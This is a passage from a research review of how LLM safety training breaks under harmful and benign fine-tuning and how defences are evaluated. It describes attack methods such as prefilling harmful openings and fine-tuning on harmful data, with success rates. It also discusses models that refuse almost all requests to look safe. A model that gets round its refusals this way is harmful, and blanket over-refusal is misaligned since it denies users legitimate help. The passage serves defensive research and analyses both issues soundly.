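If there were a dose-response relation, each increase in safety training would predictably reduce harm after a given attack. The clearest sign of one comes from Llama-2-7B with DPO, where nearly tripling the safety data lowered the ASR by 36 or 37 points after mathematics and Alpaca training. But the same increase did not help against identity shifting, and for Mistral-7B the ASR after mathematics training went up.

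It is tempting to combine the experiments into one larger curve, but they differ in too many ways.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| With and without SFT (Huang and colleagues) | Base model, attack | Whether the model had learned to answer in sentences |
| 22,500 to 65,600 examples (Perin and colleagues) | Base model, method, data source, later training | Number of updates |
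| Three released models (Gong and colleagues) | Attack | Developer, training data, method |
| Three alignment losses (Akram and colleagues) | Base model, safety data, epochs, attack | Whether alignment also used harmful data |
| Similar and dissimilar safety data (Hsiung and colleagues) | Base model, number of examples, later training | Possibly the topics of the safety examples |

The results for Llama-2-7B in different papers can't be compared by number of alignment examples alone, because the fine-tuning data and the safety tests also differ. In *Vaccine*, the SFT model had 2,000 alignment examples and a harmful score of 48.6 after benign fine-tuning on film reviews, measured by a moderation model on BeaverTails questions. In the appendix of Perin and colleagues, the DPO model had 22,500 examples and an ASR of 53% after fine-tuning on mathematics, measured by GPT-4o mini on AdvBench instructions.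 Plotting these two scores against the number of examples would suggest that eleven times as much alignment data made the model slightly worse, even though the scores measure different things.

The number of examples is also the wrong measure of alignment training if LoX can change robustness without adding any, or if a well-chosen subset can replace a full dataset. Safety before the attack is no better, since models that all started with an ASR of about 0% had very different ASRs afterward. The size of the weight change might work as a measure within a single alignment recipe, but it wouldn't distinguish safety training from other training.

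Any curve would also depend on the attack. Differences in alignment can produce very different scores when the later training is mild, but most models score similarly once it is strong enough. Gong and colleagues found this convergence in three more models. Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B had ASRs of 2%, 6% and 30% before harmful fine-tuning, and 89%, 86% and 80% after it. Even LoX stopped helping when Perin and colleagues raised the learning rate of the mathematics training to 1e-4. An experiment with a single attack can therefore find a large effect of alignment or none, depending on how strong the attack is.

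A convincing test would align one base model on nested subsets of one dataset, starting at about 1,000 examples, and give every model the same number of updates. It would then attack each model with several amounts of harmful data. It would also need to repeat every run, because the same aligned Mistral-7B had an ASR of 0% after one identity-shifting attack and 68% after another.

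## Does thorough safety training break in a different way?

A model with more safety training may take longer to fail under fine-tuning but still fail in the same way as a model with less. If so, experiments on small self-aligned models can show how refusals fail in production-aligned models, even if the speed differs. But if the two kinds of model fail for different reasons, a defence that works on one might not work on the other.

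Researchers have several explanations for why refusals are so fragile, and they tested most of them on released chat models.

| Explanation | Models in the main experiments | Who did the safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals depend on the first few tokens | Llama-2-7B-chat, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Developer |
| Fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Developer, with extra training by the researchers in some versions |
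| Models revert towards their pretraining | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B, smaller Qwen models, TinyLlama | Researchers |
| Fine-tuning moves the weights out of a safe region | Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Vicuna-7B | Developer |

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. On the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark, Llama-2-7B-chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

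To find out where the chat model differs from its base model, they compared the two models' predictions one token at a time. They took a harmful answer $y$ to each instruction $x$ from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position $k$, both models saw the instruction and the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, and each gave a probability to every possible next token $v$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ:

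$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The divergence between the chat model and the base model is zero if they agree exactly. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

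Two further tests support this. When Qi and colleagues began the chat model's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, its ASR was 42.1%. When they began the base model's response with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model has presumably learned from ordinary text that people who open with a refusal rarely go on to help.

The proposed cause applies just as well to in-house alignment. In SFT, people write refusals that start at the first token, and nobody naturally writes an answer that begins with bomb-making instructions and then refuses. In RLHF, a model that reliably refuses from the start almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one. A dataset of 5,000 refusals lacks examples of this recovery, as does Meta's much larger dataset.

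This also helps explain why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens, so those predictions changed most. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates and to 87.9% after six.

They then tested whether protecting those tokens would stop the attack. Their training objective penalises changes in the model's predictions, with a strong penalty on the first five tokens and a weak one on the rest. This reduced the ASR after the attack from 88.9% to 4.6%. With the weak penalty on every token, the ASR was 86.2%, so the protection came from the strong penalty on the first five. This is good evidence that the attack on the chat model works mainly by changing the opening of the answer.

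Benign fine-tuning also changes the opening of responses, but for a reason that may not apply to self-aligned models. Chat models learn to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the examples in many customer datasets go straight to the answer. Removing the stock opening takes large updates at the first few tokens, and Qi and colleagues suspect that these updates also disrupt refusals. On a dataset of dialogue summaries, the ASR reached 22.1% after ten updates and only 25.5% after more than 600.

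The usual in-house alignment dataset contains no ordinary requests, so a self-aligned model has little chance to learn those friendly openings. If the explanation is right, instruction training makes a chat model vulnerable to benign data in a way that a self-aligned model isn't. The weakness also seems easy to reduce. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates cut the final ASR on the summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%, but it had no effect against the 100 harmful examples.

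### Can training make refusals deeper?

If shallow refusals are the problem, a model that can refuse in the middle of a harmful answer should be harder to break. Qi and colleagues built one by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer starts and then switches abruptly to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other behaviour. They would have preferred to include the refusal examples in the original alignment training, but only Meta could do that.

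After five tokens of a harmful answer, the new model's ASR was 2.8%, compared with 42.1% for the original. Its ASR was also lower after fine-tuning on the dialogue summaries (2.1% versus 23.4%) and on the 100 harmful examples (55.2% versus 88.9%), though attacks still succeeded more than half the time after the harmful examples. The original chat model never had the extra safety training, so depth may not account for all of the improvement.

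Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that this extra depth can disappear quickly. They tested a version of Gemma-2-9b-it with the same kind of deepening by starting its response with the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The model refused to continue about 90% of the time before fine-tuning, and about 10% of the time after 50 updates of benign fine-tuning on Alpaca. The fine-tuning was mild by the standards of this literature, with LoRA and a learning rate of 1e-5.

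The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured whether the model could stop partway through a harmful answer, while the 2.1% from Qi and colleagues is for ordinary harmful prompts. Benign fine-tuning could remove the ability to stop partway and leave the opening refusals mostly intact. The Gemma result is therefore evidence that deeper refusals are fragile too, but it doesn't show that the deepened model would comply with a plain harmful request.

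Zhang and colleagues also found shallow refusals in models with more elaborate safety training. When their responses began with 25 tokens of a harmful answer, several released models went from refusing almost every AdvBench request to refusing fewer than 10%. They included gpt-oss, which OpenAI had trained to reason about a safety policy. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, did better but refused fewer than 25% after 100 tokens of a harmful answer.

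How developers run safety training may matter more than how much of it they do. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer. It also made the models more resistant to prefilled harmful openings. The Gemma result suggests that resistance to fine-tuning is a separate question.

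### A broken link near the output

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the damage in particular layers instead of particular tokens. They propose that a model learns to recognise harmful content during pretraining, and that safety training links this recognition to refusals. Fine-tuning would then break the link, mostly in the last layers, but leave the recognition intact.

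Their main evidence comes from the Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive a model's behaviour is to small changes in its weights. For each of $N$ harmful prompts with a refusal as the target answer, they calculated the gradient $g_i$, which gives the effect of each weight on the log-probability of that refusal. They did this separately for each weight matrix and averaged the products:

$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \, g_i^{\top}$$

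Each eigenvector of $\hat{F}$ is a direction in which the weights could move, and its eigenvalue measures how sensitive the refusals are to that move. Guo and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, the sharpness. Moving the aligned model's weights a small distance $\alpha$ in the most sensitive direction changes the refusal behaviour by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\alpha^2$, so when the sharpness is large, a small update can do a lot of damage.

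Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-aligned model on 100 Alpaca examples and measured the sharpness before and after. In a weight matrix near the end of the last layer, sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusals. In the equivalent test with a model trained to answer science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold. They conclude that benign fine-tuning makes the refusal link fragile while mostly sparing other knowledge.

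The rise in sharpness could be a symptom of the failure instead of its cause. The gradient is close to zero when a model gives a refusal a probability close to 1. If fine-tuning makes the refusal unlikely, the gradient grows, and the measured sharpness usually grows with it. This would also explain why safety training had lowered the sharpness about a hundredfold. Accuracy on the science questions fell only from 90.9% to 77.4%, so we would expect sharpness to rise less there. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the sharpness in the middle layers continued to fall during fine-tuning.

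Another of their tests gives little information about where in the network the damage occurred. They took the last layer's output from the aligned model, at the position where the answer starts, and inserted it into the fine-tuned model. This restored 96.9% of the gap between the scores for refusal words and compliance words. But after the last layer, a model only normalises the result and converts it into token scores, so the swap would restore almost all of the gap wherever the damage had occurred.

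Better evidence comes from converting each layer's state into token scores. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those for compliance words rose earlier and higher. The model still had some tendency to refuse, but a stronger tendency to comply overrode it.

### Which of these models did the researchers align?

Guo and colleagues started from two released models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made two more versions of each by adding their own safety training, one with 256 examples and one with about 10,000. The larger set paired harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with refusals written by GPT-4o. Because the extra versions combine production and in-house alignment, they are not comparable to a base model fine-tuned only on refusals.

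The table gives each version's ASR on HEx-PHI, as a percentage, before and after benign fine-tuning on Alpaca.

| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples added | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 added | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
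| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 added | 0.0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 added | 0.0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Safety training on 256 examples made both models look perfectly safe, but after fine-tuning they were less safe than the released versions in seven of eight comparisons. Brief extra training on refusals apparently improved the test score without making the refusals last. The 10,000-example versions did better than the 256-example ones in seven of eight comparisons but did not consistently beat the released models.

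Most in-house experiments use LoRA, and its effect on safety is much smaller than that of training all the weights. Training all the weights on 100 examples took only 25 updates and raised the ASR of the released Llama model to 75.4%, while with LoRA it stayed at 2.4%. Full training also did more general damage than Guo and colleagues' emphasis on refusals suggests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, the released Llama model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. The model trained on 5,000 examples scored close to guessing, so its ASR is weak evidence of how refusals fail in a usable model.

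Guo and colleagues also aligned a Llama-3.1 model with DPO. They call the starting model just "the base model", but it was probably the released instruct model, like the others. The DPO model's ASR went from 0% to 66.96% after 100 Alpaca examples and to 67.88% after 5,000. DPO didn't prevent the collapse, and almost all of the damage came early, as with the dialogue summaries in Qi and colleagues' work. But Guo and colleagues report only the ASR for this model and didn't repeat the Fisher analysis. Two models can reach the same ASR for different reasons, so the result is weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

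They argue that the underlying safety knowledge survives because refusals were easy to restore. After the 100-example fine-tuning, ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%. Without any training, starting each answer with "I'm sorry" also lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.85% for the Llama model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.12% for the one with 10,000.

Qi and colleagues got a similar improvement from "I'm sorry" on a base model with no safety training, so the effect doesn't show that safety training survived. But the two Llama models started from the same release and went through the same fine-tuning, and the apology worked much better on the one with more safety data. More safety training may therefore have a lasting effect that ordinary test prompts no longer reveal.

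A similar problem affects a classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on models' internal states to detect harmful answers. It still flagged more than 99% of them after 1,000 updates of benign fine-tuning. But it worked almost as well on a DeepSeek model that rarely refused, so it probably detects an understanding of harmful text that doesn't depend on safety training. This supports the first half of the routing account, that models recognise harm even when they don't refuse, but it's much weaker evidence about where the link between recognition and refusal breaks.

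### Reverting towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuning pulls any model back towards its pretraining, because the model learned from far more pretraining data than alignment data. They call this property elasticity, and their explanation doesn't depend on refusals.

The argument treats a language model as a compression program. Predictable text takes fewer bits to store, so a model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space overall by fitting the largest dataset best. Suppose that a model has learned from a pretraining dataset $\mathcal{D}_1$ and a much smaller alignment dataset $\mathcal{D}_2$, and then has to accommodate a small third dataset $\mathcal{D}_3$. Compression gets worse for both of the first two, but at very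 different rates:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k \, \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_3|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}$$

Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses each dataset, and $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining data and a million tokens of alignment data, $k$ would be 2 million. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to a stiff spring and a soft one joined end to end. Pulling on the pair stretches the soft spring much further than the stiff one.

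The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets jointly. In practice, models are trained on the datasets in sequence, and the pretraining data is no longer present during fine-tuning, so nothing directly trains the model to keep fitting it. The theorem also can't explain why some kinds of fine-tuning damage refusals so much more than others of the same size. It's better to treat the theorem as an analogy that can be used to come up with experiments.

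Ji and colleagues aligned base models themselves, training Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe BeaverTails answers. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 unsafe answers. Models with more safe data started out safer but lost that safety faster, and ended up less safe after the unsafe training. The decline later slowed, which they interpret as the model getting close to its pretrained behaviour. They found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, so it doesn't seem specific to safety.

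This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's own theorem. A larger alignment dataset makes $k$ smaller (a stiffer spring, in the analogy), which should make the alignment more durable. The safe and unsafe answers both came from BeaverTails, so a simpler explanation for the faster decline may be that a model trained longer on BeaverTails questions also learned the unsafe answers more easily.

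Ji and colleagues then tested whether elasticity grows with scale. They repeated the experiment on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and on TinyLlama checkpoints saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. With more parameters or more pretraining, the decline was faster at first and slower later. If this continued, large production models would be easier to return to their pretrained behavior than the small models used in most experiments.

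That would be a big extrapolation. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the pretraining data varied by only half. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, so they might pick up unsafe behaviour faster even without a particular tendency to revert to their pretrained behaviour. The experiment also didn't vary how thoroughly a developer had aligned the models. Ji and colleagues leave open how strongly elasticity depends on model size.

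### How far can the weights move?

A fourth explanation treats safety as a region in the space of possible weights. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights $\theta$ of four released chat models in random directions and measured the ASR along the way:

$$f(\alpha) = \text{ASR}(\theta + \alpha \hat{d}\,)$$

They scaled the random direction $\hat{d}$ to the size of each layer's weights, so $\alpha = 0.1$ means a move of 10% of that size. In all four models, the ASR stayed about the same over a range of small moves and then rose sharply. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a safety basin. Yang and colleagues define it as the set of moves, up to a given size, for which the ASR stays below a chosen threshold, and their AsFT defence tries to keep fine-tuning inside it. General abilities instead declined gradually as the weights moved away from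 the original.

To compare models, Peng and colleagues averaged the safety margin, $100 - \text{ASR}$, over moves of up to half the size of the weights. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored highest, followed by Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. All four had looked almost equally safe before the moves, with ASRs of 2.5% or less. Peng and colleagues report that a higher score also predicts a safer model after fine-tuning.

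This is some evidence that more thoroughly aligned models can tolerate larger weight changes before becoming unsafe, since Vicuna was tuned mainly on chat conversations. But comparing four models from different developers can't separate the effect of safety training from that of their other differences. The comparison included no self-aligned base model, although measuring one would be straightforward. Peng and colleagues also found wider basins in larger models, which seems to conflict with the finding that larger models lose their alignment faster.

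Both findings could be true because fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random. Yang and colleagues' tests with harmful updates suggest that a basin can be wide in random directions but have a very close edge in the direction an attacker chooses.

Benign fine-tuning might also reach the edge by a curved path. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even if the first updates avoid the directions that matter for safety, the curvature of the training loss gradually bends the path towards them. The distance moved in those directions then grows with the square of training time. Damage grows with the square of the distance, so it grows with the fourth power of time:

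$$\text{damage} \propto (t^2)^2 = t^4$$

Doubling the training time would make the damage 16 times as large, at least while the approximation holds. This predicts a slow start, but Qi and colleagues found that most of the damage from benign data came in the first ten updates. ASR and the loss in the theory are different quantities, so this finding doesn't strictly contradict the theory. Still, the theory seems to describe the sudden failures in these experiments poorly.

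### One mechanism or several?

Shallow refusals and a broken link near the output could be two descriptions of the same failure, because a refusal begins at the first token and the last layers produce the scores that decide that token. The safety basin mostly describes how far a model's weights can move before the model fails, without identifying what fails.

The most common kind of in-house alignment plausibly shares a mechanism with Llama-2-7B-chat's. A model trained on thousands of similar refusals is likely to learn the same shortcut, because changing the opening of a response is enough to produce a refusal. Researchers who align Llama-2-7B themselves could easily check this by measuring the per-token KL divergence between their model and the base model, then comparing it with the divergence for Meta's chat model.

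The case is weaker for models aligned on the original BeaverTails answers, as in *Vaccine* and *Lisa*. Many of those answers are harmless replies with no stock opening, so the model's safety can't depend entirely on a few fixed words. An attack on such a model may have to change its output throughout the answer. A defence that protects only the first five tokens could work well on a chat model but badly on a model aligned this way, even though both started from Llama-2-7B.

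More alignment data also appears to slow the failure. In *LoX*, Perin and colleagues found this for Llama-2-7B after benign fine-tuning, and results from the versions that Guo and colleagues made with 256 and 10,000 examples are mostly consistent with it. The mechanism could still be the same, with extra training making the opening refusal more probable, so that it takes more updates to overturn. A small in-house experiment can therefore identify the right weakness but greatly overstate how quickly benign data exposes it.

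More safety data doesn't seem to help much against training that directly opposes the alignment. Ji and colleagues found that it made the decline faster, and the Llama model with more safety data ended up slightly less safe after Perin and colleagues' identity-shifting attack. Results from self-aligned models are therefore more likely to apply to released chat models when the attack uses plainly harmful data than when the customer's data is benign.

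## How can in-house alignment distort a defence's result?

Researchers usually report a defence's benefit as the gap in harmful score between an undefended and a defended model after the same attack on both. With in-house alignment, they also produce the undefended model themselves, so a gap of 30 points may reflect their alignment run as much as their defence.

### Retained safety

The harmful score after an attack, $A$, depends on how safe the model was at the start and on how much of that safety it lost. Two more scores help to separate these. $B$ is the harmful score before the attack. $U$ is the score of the never-aligned model after the same attack, when there was no safety training to lose. The share of its safety that a model retained is

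$$R = \frac{U - A}{U - B}$$

$R$ is 1 if the attack changed nothing, and 0 if the aligned model ended up as harmful as the never-aligned one.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They assume $U = 60$ for both models.

| | Before the attack ($B$) | After, undefended | After, defended | $R$ undefended | $R$ defended | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-aligned model | 5 | 50 | 20 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 30 |
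| Production-aligned model | 1 | 25 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 5 |

Both defended models end with a score of 20, but the defence seems six times as effective on the self-aligned one, only because the undefended models' scores differ. The attack raised the production-aligned model's score by only 24 points, so no defence could have lowered it by 30.

The example assumes that the defended score stays the same when the starting model changes, but a defence might instead remove a fixed proportion of the harm. In the example, the defence cut the self-aligned model's score by 60%. The same cut would lower the production-aligned model's score from 25 to 10, a 15-point reduction. Only an experiment with both models can show which assumption is more accurate.

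One weakness of $R$ is that it is very sensitive to $U$. The two published values of $U$ for a never-aligned Llama-2-7B, from nearly identical set-ups, were 77.6 and 54.5. The undefended self-aligned model in the table would have an $R$ of 0.38 with the first value and 0.09 with the second. So $U$ has to come from the same experiment as $A$ and $B$.

$R$ is informative only alongside $A$ and $B$, because an unsafe model can also have a high $R$. In the *Vaccine* runs with 10% harmful data, $U$ was 77.6 and the SFT-aligned model scored 55.2. Using that model's score after clean fine-tuning, 48.6, in place of $B$ gives an $R$ of 0.77. This value suggests durable alignment, even though the model answered more than half of the questions harmfully.

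### A weak undefended baseline

The more harmful the undefended model becomes, the more room a defence has to improve on it, which raises the defence's measured benefit. Comparing two papers shows something like this with real defences. *Antibody* reran Vaccine, Lisa and Booster with a recipe close to the one in the *Booster* paper and got much safer undefended models. These are the harmful scores for Llama-2-7B when 20% of the customer's data was harmful.

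| | School mathematics, *Booster* | School mathematics, *Antibody* | SST2, *Booster* | SST2, *Antibody* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (SFT) | 40.0 | 23.9 | 61.7 | 36.3 |
| Vaccine | 24.6 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 44.2 |
| Lisa | 14.9 | 5.9 | 39.1 | 22.9 |
| Booster | 17.3 | 9.1 | 25.5 | 14.3 |

Each defence removed fewer points in *Antibody* on both tasks. Vaccine's benefit on mathematics fell from 15.4 points to 0.3, and on SST2 the model was more harmful with Vaccine than with no defence.

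The undefended score differs by 16 to 25 points between *Antibody* and *Booster*, even though the two papers follow nearly the same recipe, and the apparent value of a defence changes with it. Nobody has shown that alignment caused the difference. The papers used different test prompts and different batch sizes, which were 16 in *Antibody* and 10 in *Booster* for both alignment and the attack.

For two of the three defences, relative reductions differed less between the two papers than reductions in points. Booster reduced the undefended score on SST2 by 59% in one paper and 61% in the other, and Lisa reduced it by 37% in both. Vaccine's relative reduction was as inconsistent as its reduction in points. A relative reduction may therefore be the better figure to quote, but both papers used models aligned in-house, so these results are no evidence that relative reductions carry over to a chat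 model.

A weak baseline can inflate the results of some defences, most plausibly those that add their own protection. LoX, which amplifies existing safety, was more effective on the model with more alignment data, presumably because it needs some safety to amplify.

### Refusing almost everything

A model that refuses nearly all requests gets a harmful score close to zero, which makes its alignment look better than it is. This effect is well established. Qwen3-4B, for example, became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly all requests when its reward covered only safety. Blanket refusals would also make any defence that preserves them look better than it is, but it is an open question whether they have inflated any published result.

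Fine-tune accuracy, the standard measure of usefulness, would probably not detect excessive refusal, because its test prompts use exactly the format that the customer's data taught the model to answer. A defended model could label film reviews correctly, refuse everything else and still do well on both headline measures.

Results on AlpacaEval, where the customer's data consists of general requests with helpful answers, hint that something like this happens. Booster's advantage over the undefended model almost disappears there, at 36.7 against 40.7 in *Booster* and 36.9 against 39.5 in *Antibody*. The full Antibody defence scored 1.2 on school mathematics but 24.2 on AlpacaEval. Training a model to answer all kinds of requests may remove blanket refusals that remain after training on narrower tasks. However, the AlpacaEval runs were also longer, with 70,000 example passes (100 epochs on 700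 examples) against 20,000 for mathematics, and the extra training could explain the result just as well.

Over-refusal also distorts the usefulness results, here by making the undefended model look worse. Huang and colleagues report that Booster raised accuracy on SST2 by an average of 2.64 points over five harmful ratios. About 86% of that gain came from the condition with no harmful data, and the average gain over the other four ratios was 0.46 points. If Huang and colleagues are right that their SFT-aligned model had learned to refuse harmless questions, most of Booster's apparent gain in usefulness comes from a defect in the baseline.

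### One source for everything

In *Booster*, the alignment data, the harmful data used to build the defence, the attack data and the test questions all come from BeaverTails. Huang and colleagues keep the defence's harmful examples separate from the attacker's, but say both are drawn from the same distribution.

Separate examples prevent a defence from simply memorising the attack, but it can still learn BeaverTails' typical topics and phrasing. This should favour Booster, RepNoise and Antibody, which train on harmful answers, over Vaccine and plain SFT, which don't. It should also lower $B$ for every model, because the test questions resemble the alignment data.

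The size of this advantage is unknown, and there is some evidence that matching data isn't enough by itself. RepNoise used the same kind of harmful data as Booster, but with 10% harmful SST2 data it scored 32.1, barely below the undefended model's 33.7. Ham and colleagues partly blamed mismatched harmful data for the poor results of older defences but didn't isolate that cause.

### An overfitted checkpoint

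The survey's alignment run repeats 1,000 examples 50 times, which risks overfitting. In *Booster*, Huang and colleagues logged the losses during a longer run on 5,000 examples, and these losses give a good idea of what late training does.

| Alignment updates | 0 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, loss on safe answers | 1.284 | 0.119 | 0.056 | 0.013 |
| Booster, loss on safe answers | 1.284 | 0.146 | 0.053 | 0.019 |

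Most of the fitting happened in the first 2,000 updates, and the remaining 8,000 went into memorising the answers more exactly. Meanwhile, the SFT model's loss on harmful answers rose from 1.582 to 3.920, but Booster's rose only to 1.736. If these losses are averages over tokens, SFT cut the typical probability of a harmful token from about 21% to 2%, and Booster only to about 18%.

Before the attack, then, harmful answers were far less likely under SFT than under Booster, yet the SFT model was the one that broke more easily. Anyone who judged the two alignment runs by how improbable they had made harmful text would have picked the wrong one. (The two models fitted the safe answers almost equally well, so memorisation alone doesn't separate them either.)

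Overfitting could distort the result in two directions. Memorised refusals may give way quickly under attack, which would inflate the defence's apparent benefit. The model may also refuse harmless prompts, which would make the checkpoint look safer than a useful model would be. These losses don't show how the intermediate checkpoints would have fared under attack. Attacking the checkpoints at 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 updates would test this with little extra compute, because the run passes through them anyway.

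*Booster* also shows that the size of the alignment dataset matters, by comparing 500 examples with 5,000. With 1,000 customer examples, Vaccine's harmful score was 60.2 with the smaller dataset and 28.3 with the larger one, while Booster's was 26.6 and 8.3. Vaccine with 500 alignment examples therefore scored almost twice as high as no defence with 5,000, which scored 33.7.

Huang and colleagues wanted to test a combination of Vaccine and Booster, and their 500-example comparison has no undefended model. The comparison therefore shows that the alignment dataset greatly changes a defended model's score, but not whether it changes the benefit of the defence. If the number of epochs stayed the same, the model also received a tenth as many updates with the smaller dataset.

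### A defence tuned to one alignment run

Booster has two main settings, the strength $\lambda$ of its extra loss term (5 by default) and the size $\alpha$ of the simulated harmful step (0.1 by default). Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 increased the harmful score from 8.3 to 72.4. Raising $\lambda$ to 20 lowered the score to 5.2, but raising it to 100 gave 77.2. The score also changed abruptly with the number of harmful examples used to build the defence. It was 5.1 with 50 examples, but between 54.0 and 65.9 with 5, 10 and 20. In every case where the score exceeded 50, the defended model was far more harmful than the undefended one.

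This sensitivity has been demonstrated. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings differ between customer tasks and that a provider can't retune an already aligned model for each customer. The best settings probably also depend on the alignment data and the length of training, since the extra term competes with the alignment loss, but that needs a separate test. If they do depend on these, a defence tuned on one in-house run will look better on that run than on another.

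Tuning alone doesn't seem to explain why Booster outperformed the other defences. Its default $\lambda$ wasn't the best value in its own sweep, and Huang and colleagues kept the same settings for all four customer tasks and also searched for good settings for Vaccine and Lisa. Uneven tuning is a bigger problem when a later paper reuses an older defence. Vaccine's poor results in *Antibody* might mean that Vaccine is weak, or that it needed a different setting for that alignment run.

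Antibody's defence depends on its alignment run by design, because it weights the customer's data by the aligned model's preference for a generic refusal. With Antibody's sharpness term in the alignment and this weighting in the fine-tuning, the harmful score on school mathematics was 4.4. Adding its refusal term to the alignment reduced the score to 1.2, so that result reflects the alignment and weighting together. The weighting might be less effective with a chat model that refuses in other words or explains at length why it won't help.

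### The choice of learning rate

The in-house model can also influence the choice of attack. In the survey, Huang and colleagues chose a low fine-tuning rate of 1e-5 partly because, at that rate, "the fine-tuning will not significantly increase the harmful score".

This is sensible advice for a provider, but it is partly circular as a test of the alignment, because the harmful score helped to select the attack it is then used to measure. A low learning rate keeps $A$ down and so raises $R$. If one model keeps its refusals at learning rates up to 2e-5 and another keeps them up to 1e-4, the two look equally durable when tested at 1e-5.

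A mild attack biases the result against the defence, because it does less damage to the undefended model and leaves less for the defence to repair. This partly offsets the error from a weak baseline, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

The low rate of 1e-5 didn't protect the in-house models very well. In *Booster*, which uses the same rate, 10% harmful data raised the undefended model's score on SST2 from 1.3 to 33.7. An alignment run that fails at this rate is almost certainly weak, but passing doesn't show that it is strong, because the test may have been easy.

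Testing at a single learning rate can hide how a defence behaves at other rates. *Antibody* varied the learning rate on its default task, and Booster's harmful score climbed rapidly as the rate rose, while Antibody's began to increase significantly only at 1e-4, ten times the default. The survey notes that later work found the early defences sensitive to the learning rate and the number of epochs. Researchers could avoid the circularity by choosing the rate based only on accuracy on the customer's task, before they look at any harmful score, and by also reporting results at a few higher rates.

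### Which controls would separate these effects?

The invented example points to the most useful control, which is to cross the two starting points with defence and no defence. That means attacking four models in the same way. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two benefits:

$$I = (A_{\text{self, none}} - A_{\text{self, def}}) - (A_{\text{prod, none}} - A_{\text{prod, def}})$$

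In the example, $I = 30 - 5 = 25$. A value near zero would mean that the defence has about the same effect, in points, on either model. $U$ comes from running the same attack on a never-aligned model, which brings the whole comparison to five attack runs.

Researchers can't insert an alignment-stage defence such as Booster into Meta's own training, so they would have to apply it to Llama-2-7B-chat as an extra round. The undefended chat model should then get an extra round of plain SFT on the same safety data. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the defence with that of more safety training. The versions that Guo and colleagues made with 256 added examples suggest that a short extra round can itself make a chat model less durable.

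The other controls are mostly cheaper, and researchers have already used parts of several.

| Control | What it would expose | Published use |
|---|---|---|
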